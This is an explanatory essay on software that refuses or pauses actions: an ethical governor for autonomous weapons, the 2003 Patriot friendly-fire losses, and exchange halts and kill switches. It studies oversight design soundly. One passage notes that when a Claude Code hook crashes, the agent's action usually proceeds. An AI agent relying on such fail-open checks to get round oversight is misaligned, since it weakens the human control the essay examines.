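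Nobody had defined "meaningful human control" precisely, so engineers did not know what to build and lawmakers did not know what to require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They begin by explaining why a person's presence is not enough. Like Baum and Laux, they do not count a reflexive button press as control. Even a person whose decision causes the attack may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may not know what the system can do. Convicting that person may be unfair and also difficult, because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity.

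For their own account of meaningful human control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own, and they need not be free from cause and effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to actions that people carry out through machines, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

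Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A landmine fails this test because it responds to weight, whether a soldier or a child steps on it. Tracing requires that people can always trace the outcome back to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

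Neither condition mentions an operator who watches the system or approves its actions. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call both conditions necessary without calling them sufficient, so a weapon could meet both and still lack meaningful human control.

### Applying both conditions to the governor

The governor could meet the tracking condition with no operator present, and it would track reasons better than an operator who fires by reflex. Its prohibitions express moral reasons that people have agreed on, such as the protection of hospitals, and its evidence statements connect those reasons to the facts of the situation. In the cemetery test, the drone's behaviour changed because a morally relevant fact was present.

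Meeting the condition in practice is much harder. The sensors must be right about the facts, and the rules must include every reason that matters. The funeral in an open field is an example of a reason that the rules can leave out, and a programmer who adds "funeral" to the list will still have missed others. Baum and colleagues point out, about rules for AI agents, that a new fact can cancel a reason that previously held. This problem is worse in war, because the enemy has an interest in producing situations that the programmers did not expect.

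Tracing is harder still, even if the governor works as designed. Arkin's team tried to ensure it with a "responsibility advisor", a program the operator must complete before each mission. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, chooses a mission, and reads its obligations one at a time along with related cases from the news. The program then shows any prohibitions that have changed since that training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

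This identifies a person, but tracing also requires that the person understand the system. The operator has read a plain-text summary of the rules but may not know how often the sensors mistake a farmer for a fighter. The lawyer who drafted the rules may not be able to read the code, and the programmer who can read it does not know where the army will send the robot. Each understands part of the system, but perhaps nobody understands enough to answer for a particular death. A long series of boxes to tick can also cause approval fatigue. In the team's feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions, but the test did not examine whether the warnings changed users' decisions.

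Tracing a decision to a person is easiest when two people override a refusal, which is what the designers most wanted to discourage. Both have read which rules they are breaking, and the system has logged their decision. Tracing is much harder when the governor wrongly permits a shot, because the only link to a person is the name typed before the mission.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a "responsibility gap". He argued that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns, because they can no longer predict what it will do. Arkin and colleagues reply that they keep such learning out of the governor. Its rules are explicit statements that people can inspect, and none of them change through learning during a mission. The system notifies the operator of any changes before the next mission. Arkin and colleagues also point out that Matthias accepted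 that people can check and correct rules stored in this form.

The reply holds for the rules but not for everything they depend on. If a robot recognises targets with a trained neural network, that part of its behaviour is learned, and no one can tell by inspecting the network which people it will misclassify. The gap is then in the sensors that supply the governor with data, rather than in the governor itself.

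Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, doubt that so much should depend on responsibility. They defend the use of autonomous weapons under just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how it is right to fight, and argue that distributing the risks of war fairly matters most. On their view, a governor that reliably protected civilians could be acceptable even if tracing sometimes failed. Being acceptable would not put it under meaningful human control, which by definition includes responsibility.

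### The case for a person's judgement in each attack

The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro think that no advance arrangement is enough, and that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also report a contrasting proposal that NATO's existing targeting procedures, in which people plan an operation and choose the weapons beforehand, provide enough control. This resembles the dispute about Article 14, which gives "natural persons" powers to intervene but leaves open how close they have to be to each decision.

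Asaro argued in 2012 that the laws of war presuppose human judgement. To decide whether an attack is proportionate, somebody has to weigh the expected deaths against the military gain and be prepared to defend the result, and a sensor cannot detect the answer. If nobody has considered the reasons for killing a particular person, the killing is arbitrary, even if a program applied the right rule and reached the same answer as a careful officer would have. This is the deepest objection to Arkin's project because better sensors and more complete rules would not meet it.

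The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that robots of the near future will not be able to distinguish combatants from civilians or judge proportionality and military necessity as the law requires, so handing them these tasks may increase the number of wrongful killings. He also ranks types of human control by how much deliberation they involve. Considering the target before starting an attack ranks highest, while having a short time to veto a target that software has chosen ranks close to the bottom because of automation bias. The stop button in Arkin's design offers only this weak kind of control.

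The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, found "broad agreement among States" on keeping human control over weapons' critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgement over a specific attack. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to deactivate them in time. Software could enforce several of those limits, but the Red Cross treats them as conditions for human judgement, not a replacement for it.

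An operator can make a required decision without thinking, which is the weakness Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven identified. That shows only that a near-time decision is not sufficient for control, which is compatible with Asaro's claim that it is necessary.

The governor is also compatible with Asaro's demand. A weapon could fire only if a person had judged and approved the attack and the governor had found no broken rule. This arrangement would prevent some lawful attacks, and automation bias might make the operator less careful, but a tired or vengeful operator could not fire at a hospital that the governor recognised. Asaro and others object to a governor that takes the person's place.

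### Matthias's criticism and Arkin's answers

Matthias (2011), *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, first attacks the comparison between the governor and Watt's device. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a safe speed, which is what Watt's device is for. An army, however, wants to win, and a governor that applied the rules impartially would sometimes favour the enemy. The people who build and operate the governor therefore have a reason to make it lenient, and Matthias concludes that it cannot control the robot effectively.

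Matthias also objects that morality does not work like a device that corrects deviations from a set value. That picture leaves out conscience and dissent. It also treats laws, rules of engagement and moral rules as the same, although an army writes its own rules of engagement and may write immoral ones. Finally, experimental governors would regulate conduct in war with software that no public body has examined.

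Matthias gives his most concrete example in an interview, Reisener and Lehr's *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012). Arkin's book quotes rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict that protect civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another passage makes enemy aircraft legitimate targets if they are flying in enemy airspace, and Matthias reads this as covering civilian airliners too. A program given both rules has contradictory instructions. Matthias also asks who has read the code, and whether the enemy, who has an interest in humane treatment, may inspect it. Independent third parties would have to build the moral component, under democratic control, before anyone could take the idea seriously.

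Matthias's remarks on dissent concern criminal orders. Some Germans saved lives by refusing orders under the Nazis, and during the Arab Spring some soldiers refused to shoot at their fellow citizens, whereas a robot would have fired.

Arkin has answered parts of this in print. On dissent, Arkin and colleagues say that a robot has a responsibility, not just a right, to refuse an unethical order, and the governor is meant to make it do so. They add that a robot has no need to defend itself and can put civilian lives above its own survival, which few soldiers could manage. The design would also partly solve the Kosovo problem, because the governor tests prohibitions first and no obligation can outweigh them. If the robot recognised an airliner as civilian, it would hold its fire whatever the other rule required.

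None of this removes the conflict of interest. The governor blocks only what its rules forbid, and a regime that wanted to fire on protesters could supply different rules or remove the governor. Soldiers, by contrast, can refuse an order even when their superiors have declared it lawful. Arkin's two-person rule and automatic reports make it harder for a single operator to abuse the robot, but they offer little protection against the institution that owns it. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* does not mention Matthias's objections.

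Matthias's argument does not straightforwardly support those who want a person to judge each attack. In the interview he calls the human in the loop a diversion that lets the public believe weapons are not really autonomous. He describes a robot that detects the flash of an enemy's gun and fires back at that spot. The enemy would have moved before a person could judge whether returning fire was right, so the robot makes sense only if it shoots by itself. Matthias would rather have an international ban, like the one on anti-personnel mines.

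### A software-called abort in US policy

The US Department of Defense has made a simpler kind of software refusal part of its policy. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. People can exercise their judgment when they choose the weapon, the place and the time, which would not satisfy Asaro.

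The directive also requires the weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The weapon's software must therefore detect when the weapon is about to exceed these limits and trigger either the stop or the request for input.

This abort requires less of the software than Arkin's governor does. A clock and a satellite receiver can establish that a weapon has run out of time or left its area, but no instrument can establish that an attack is disproportionate. The people who planned the attack also set the limits, so a stop at the boundary carries out their decision and makes it easier to trace the result to them. But the abort does not prevent an attack on a bad target within the time and area limits, such as a school bus.

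Human judgement and the software-called abort are separate requirements in the directive, and a weapon has to meet both. The abort supports human judgement by keeping the weapon within the situation that people considered when they launched it.

### The UN talks of November 2026

International law contains no comparable rule specific to autonomous weapons, and an attempt to start negotiating one failed in November 2026. The talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Decisions there need consensus, so any state can block them. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

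*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts the talks in detail from the point of view of someone who wanted a treaty. A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Over the following days the text lost most of its content. By two o'clock on the morning of Saturday 21 November, the draft referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

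Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a group of experts will keep drafting the document until 2028 and that the group's recommendation is due to address whether it should be legally binding. Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention. The existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, but they do not define meaningful human control or settle whether a person has to judge each attack.

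## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: a refusal that software should have called

Arkin's ethical governor was a prototype, but the US Army was already using a simpler software refusal when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Its Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft from the ground, could send an approaching aircraft a coded radio query. A correct reply marked the aircraft as friendly and blocked an attack on it. The soldiers in the battery could also refuse to fire. On 23 March a Patriot missile nevertheless destroyed a British Tornado, and ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The two incidents killed three airmen. The Tornado is the clearer case because investigators established that it did not answer the query and that its crew did not know their equipment had failed.

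### From radar track to launch

Two soldiers ran a battery's part of the air battle from a truck compartment, sitting side by side at radar screens. When the radar detected an object, the computer followed it as a "track" and classified it by its flight path and other characteristics. One classification was anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals and so threatens the battery.

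The radio query is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground unit sends a signal and equipment on the aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the computer from classifying the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and so prevented the attack. The software could make this refusal without any human action.

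*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how the crew's own power to refuse depended on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire unless an operator authorises it, which gives the crew a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. In automatic mode, the crew has what they call a switch: the battery fires unless an operator stops it, so a crew that hesitates in effect agrees to fire. Operators in either mode can also abort a missile in flight.

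Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception.

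### The loss of the Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The Patriot missile struck it at 2.48 a.m. local time, at almost 18,000 feet, and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

Ground crew tested the aircraft's Mode 4 IFF equipment before engine start and found that it worked. The navigator later checked the switches at the appropriate times. Yet the Board of Inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission. It considered a power supply failure the most likely explanation, and found that the cockpit might not show some failures of this kind. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the aircrew could not follow it without knowing about the fault.

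The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications suite was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working in isolation, not that the weapon was making its own decisions.

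As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery, and the crew had about one minute to decide what to do. The IFF query got no reply, and they fired under their self-defence rules. The Board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

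According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website, the other Tornado's IFF was working. With a full air picture, the Patriot crew might have recognised the supposed missile as the second aircraft of a pair.

British and American investigators agreed that the soldiers had followed their rules. US Central Command, which ran the war, called the shot "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment. The Board listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors; the others included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training.

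The Board also contradicted early reports that blamed the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the Tornado had apparently missed the zone for returning friendly aircraft. According to other accounts, the crew had failed to switch on the IFF. The Board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures and that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, deliberately or by accident.

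Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, while the Board gives a minute. The Board's figure is more credible because the Board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, whereas Hawley mentions the ten seconds only in passing. It is also unclear whether the crew had to order the launch or only failed to stop it. The Board says the crew launched the missile, which suggests an order, but Hawley traces both of the 2003 losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

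### Why nobody noticed the failure

A correct IFF reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply can mean that the object is an enemy aircraft or a missile, that a friendly aircraft's equipment is broken, or that the battery lacks the right codes. These cases all looked the same to the soldiers at the screen. When the software failed to refuse a friendly aircraft as a target, they saw what they would have seen with a real enemy target.

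The failure also weakened the crew's ability to refuse. The computer treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the failure helped put the missile symbol on the screen. The unanswered query then appeared to confirm the symbol, even though the same missing reply had helped produce it. The crew had little other information to contradict the symbol, and the Army had trained them to trust the system.

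When a Claude Code hook crashes, the agent's action usually goes ahead, and the IFF failure likewise allowed the Patriot to fire. In software, the obvious remedy is to block the action whenever the check fails, but a Patriot battery cannot simply hold fire whenever an IFF query gets no reply, because a real missile never replies and the battery would never intercept one. The alternative is to detect the failure earlier. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to show a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Either measure could have alerted the airmen in time to use the procedure for a failed IFF.

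### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, some Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley explains that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot, and standby gave people that pause without depending on IFF.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which made the same error. Seconds later, a second battery also detected what it took to be a missile heading for it and the troops it was defending. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre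 ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley describes the order differently. The officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for a shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once, with no pause between preparation and firing. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

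The sources also disagree about what the radar detected. Central Command found that the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile, and Hawley's 2007 report likewise says that the system misclassified the jet. In 2017, however, Hawley wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. In this account, the Patriot missile flew towards the false track, searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relied partly on unnamed Army sources, reported that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working, so the question may never be settled.

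An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, and a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

According to Riggs's sources, the crew nearest the supposed missile had access to data showing whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the launch came before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of another battery saw the symbol for White's companion aircraft change to that of a missile and received orders to fire. The officers there had more time, examined the flight data and held their fire. If this account is right, people using the same kind of equipment successfully refused to fire that night.

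### Four thousand friendly flights for each missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success, because batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, there may have been millions of opportunities for a radar to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

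The ratio matters to a crew deciding whether to believe a missile symbol. Suppose, for illustration, that the software had mistaken one flight in every 4,500 for a missile. It would have produced about nine false missiles during the war, as many as there were real ones, and a crew that trusted every symbol would have been wrong half the time. Hawley calculates that 18 per cent of the actual engagements by US Patriot units, two of 11, were against friendly aircraft.

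The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. The full report is classified, and the public summary gives no failure rate. The board also found that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

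Hawley's team studied the losses at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre. Vane described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team found automation bias among the crews but put most of the blame on earlier decisions. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" in training and considered the weapon too lethal for crews trained to such a low standard.

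Riggs reported a similar lapse during the build-up to the invasion. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but the Army later acknowledged in an internal document that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Crews there saw false tracks too. In one case, an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst into a command post shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

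US policy already required "positive human control" of such weapons, but the phrase was as poorly defined as "meaningful human control" was at first. Hawley writes that, in practice, officials could consider the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the crew's formal powers.

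### Other ways to prevent the losses

The silent failure alone would not have destroyed the Tornado. A better-trained crew, a slower firing mode or more reliable identification might each have prevented one or both losses, so the case does not prove that software should never call a refusal.

The battery that spared White's companion is the best evidence that training helps, though its crew also had more time. The following day, according to Riggs's sources, a battery's radar showed 15 missiles at once while the crew had no contact with the command centre. They had authority to fire but also held back, because they no longer trusted the system. That kind of distrust could be disastrous in a real attack, so crews need to learn when the software is likely to be wrong. This proved difficult to teach. During a 2006 test of upgraded Patriot software, shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions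 that lead to them were still too frequent, according to Hawley, who had warned beforehand that the test unit's training was going badly.

A slower mode would have given the software time to correct itself in the Tornado case. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a feature the Army later added that stops the battery from firing until an operator explicitly consents. Returning a launcher to "ready" therefore no longer starts an attack, so Weapon Safe could have prevented the accidental launch in Hawley's version of the F/A-18 case. It would have helped less in the Tornado case if, as the Board's wording suggests, the crew chose to fire, because operators with no reason to doubt the screen are likely to consent.

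Reliable identification has the strongest support in the Tornado case, because the Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. Loading the Mode 1 codes might also have helped, but perhaps not if a power failure had disabled all the aircraft's IFF equipment. The Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair Mode 4 and also provide safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would protect a friendly aircraft even if it could not reply. Better IFF might not have saved White if the computer was following a false track, because the fatal shot would then have been a response to an object that did not exist.

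After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, imposed a stricter rule that barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, and that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq launched no more for them to intercept.

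## Trading halts and kill switches: pauses called by exchange software

An exchange can usually stop with much less harm than a Patriot crew, which could lose the people it was defending if it held fire by mistake. If an exchange's computers stop matching buyers with sellers for a few seconds, traders keep what they own and can use the time to enter new orders, so a brief halt is close to a safe state. Exchanges therefore let software call halts without human approval, and trading firms let software reject orders. Four events between 2010 and 2022 left enough evidence to judge when this works.

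### Checks, halts and kill switches

An order must first pass limits on its price and size. The trading firm's software applies some of these limits, and the exchange can apply others. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) describes how the systems of CME Group, the futures exchange operator Duffy chaired, reject bids far above the market price and offers far below it. People could not do this by hand, since those systems handled more than three million messages in one hour on 6 May 2010.

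Firms can set these limits as hard or soft blocks. A hard block cancels the order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block displays a warning that the trader can dismiss. Software detects the problem in both cases, but with a soft block the trader decides whether the order goes ahead.

A trading halt suspends one product or a whole market. Exchange software calls it when a price moves past a threshold that people have set and published in advance. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the levels for US share index futures as falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent. Outside US trading hours, CME Group also pauses S&P 500 futures for two minutes if they move more than 3.5 per cent within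 an hour.

A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and may also block new ones. A trader or risk manager can press it, and software can trigger it when losses reach a limit. It cannot undo completed trades, so the firm still holds the resulting positions.

### A five-second pause on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, an event now known as the flash crash. Much of the early selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

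Stop orders made the fall steeper. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price drops to a set level, so each one that executes can push the price down to the next. At 2:45:27 p.m. New York time, the E-mini was trading just under 1,070 points. Selling pushed it to 1,062, which triggered a stop order for 150 contracts. That order and the ones it set off pushed the price to 1,059. Another 150 contracts took it to 1,056, and there were more stop orders at lower prices.

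CME's Stop Price Logic software checks for this kind of cascade. It calculates whether the next stop orders would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 points, or about half a per cent. If they would, it stops matching orders for five seconds. During the pause, traders can change or cancel orders and enter new ones, except market orders, which accept any available price.

The software called the pause at 2.45:28. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097.

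Duffy, CME's chairman, credits the pause with stopping the decline. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but in the regulators' account, as FOW reports it, selling pressure also eased and buyers returned after the pause. The best evidence against Duffy is that SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-mini and trades like a share, had no such pause and started to recover at almost the same moment. Buyers might therefore have returned anyway. However, the prices of SPY and the E-mini normally move together, and the E-mini recovered first, so SPY may have followed it.

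The market only partly recovered after the pause. Staff of the US futures regulator found that the gap between bids and offers soon narrowed to its usual size but that far fewer orders than usual were waiting to trade, according to FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

It also covered only the futures. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) could slow trading in a single stock, but orders could go to other venues that did not slow down with it. Accenture traded at one cent nearly two minutes after the NYSE had slowed its trading. Duffy blames the rerouted orders for this and for similar falls in Procter & Gamble and 3M. The times in the testimony support this explanation for Accenture and Procter & Gamble but not for 3M, which reached its low almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed its trading.

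No market-wide halt occurred that day. The Dow Jones index fell by just under 10 per cent, and at that hour the rules required a fall of 20 per cent.

### More than a thousand halts on 24 August 2015

After the flash crash, US exchanges adopted a common plan for pausing individual stocks, called "limit up-limit down". Software calculates a band around each stock's recent price and prevents trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that stock pauses on every exchange, so orders cannot move to another venue as orders for Accenture stock did.

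The plan's hardest test came on Monday 24 August 2015, when a fall in Asian markets spread to the United States. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, counted 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange, and 220 were in other securities. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* puts all 1,278 in exchange-traded products, but the InvestmentNews breakdown is probably right, since its figures add up to the total. Trading in each affected product halted about three times on average, while four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no halts.

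Traders judge what a fund is worth from the prices of the shares it holds. That morning many of those prices were missing, partly because of a manual step. People help open stocks on the NYSE, especially on volatile days. Only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies had opened by 9.35, five minutes after the official start, rising to 86 per cent by 9.45. The figures come from an SEC staff study, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces in summary.

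The halts added to the difficulty. To end one, the exchange holds an auction to find a new price, and NYSE Arca, which listed only exchange-traded products, limited how far that price could be from the last trade. The limit was 5 per cent for products priced up to $25, 2 per cent for those up to $50 and 1 per cent for those above $50. If a fund had last traded at $60 in the panic while its holdings were worth $70, the auction could set a price no higher than $60.60. Buyers would then push the price to the top of the new band and trigger another halt. According to the fund industry association ICI, some halts began within a minute of a product opening or reopening.

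NYSE Arca conceded in a Federal Register notice, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015), that its auction limits "were too narrow". It proposed widening them to 10, 5 and 3 per cent while it studied the problem.

The market-wide halt had the opposite fault and did not trigger. SPY fell 7.8 per cent at its lowest point, and the value of its holdings at current prices fell 8 per cent. But the halt software uses the official S&P 500 index, which counted each unopened NYSE stock at its closing price from the previous Friday. The index therefore fell only 5.2 per cent, short of the 7 per cent trigger. With current prices, the rule would presumably have stopped all trading for 15 minutes. As with the Tornado's missing radio reply, the number the software used did not show that information was missing.

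The exchanges then rewrote the rules for reopening. Previously, if a stock's home exchange had not reopened it after ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it without an official price. The SEC approved a change that keeps the pause in place until the home exchange reopens the stock, unless a technical fault prevents it from doing so (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, Federal Register, 2017). Nobody may resume trading without a price band. The exchanges expected these changes to reduce repeat pauses.

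The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) plan still covers only the regular trading day, from 9.30 a.m. to 4 p.m., according to the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*. Its rules continue to change, and a 2026 SEC document concerns an amendment that Nasdaq submitted on 27 May.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes without a stop

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital had people watching its trading but no software to stop it. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how the router went wrong.

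In the preceding days, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. As a result, when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending new orders without stopping.

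Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight could have caught the fault before trading began. From about 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, employees generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30.

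After the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight added an average of more than $2 million in unwanted positions every second that morning.

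The employees then guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the employees tried to repair it while it was still trading.

An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have cut the loss. Knight could have built one, because it already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group. The account that exceeded its limit also held positions from other sources, so a hard stop at $2 million might sometimes have interrupted legitimate business, but even a $200 million limit would have taken effect within minutes.

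### A mistyped order at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, an order at Citigroup's London trading arm triggered both soft and hard blocks. A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars, creating a basket worth $444 billion. *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes how the bank's systems handled the basket.

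| Step | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader intends to sell | – | $58 million |
| Trader enters | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trader confirms the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| Trading system turns away (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system begins to sell | 284 | $189 billion |
| Trading system suspends during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
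| Still free to trade when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold by then | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The software listed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, which showed 18 at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks and investment firms in Britain, 65 of the warnings came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. The soft blocks stopped nothing because the trader dismissed all their warnings with one click, without scrolling down.

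A failed data feed had also spoiled the most useful warning, the one about the value of the whole basket, which stated only that the value could not be found. The same failure misled the trader, who had checked the order's value on the screen. Without a price for the index, the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of minus one and displayed minus 58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. However, the trader also clicked "OK" on a final confirmation window that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

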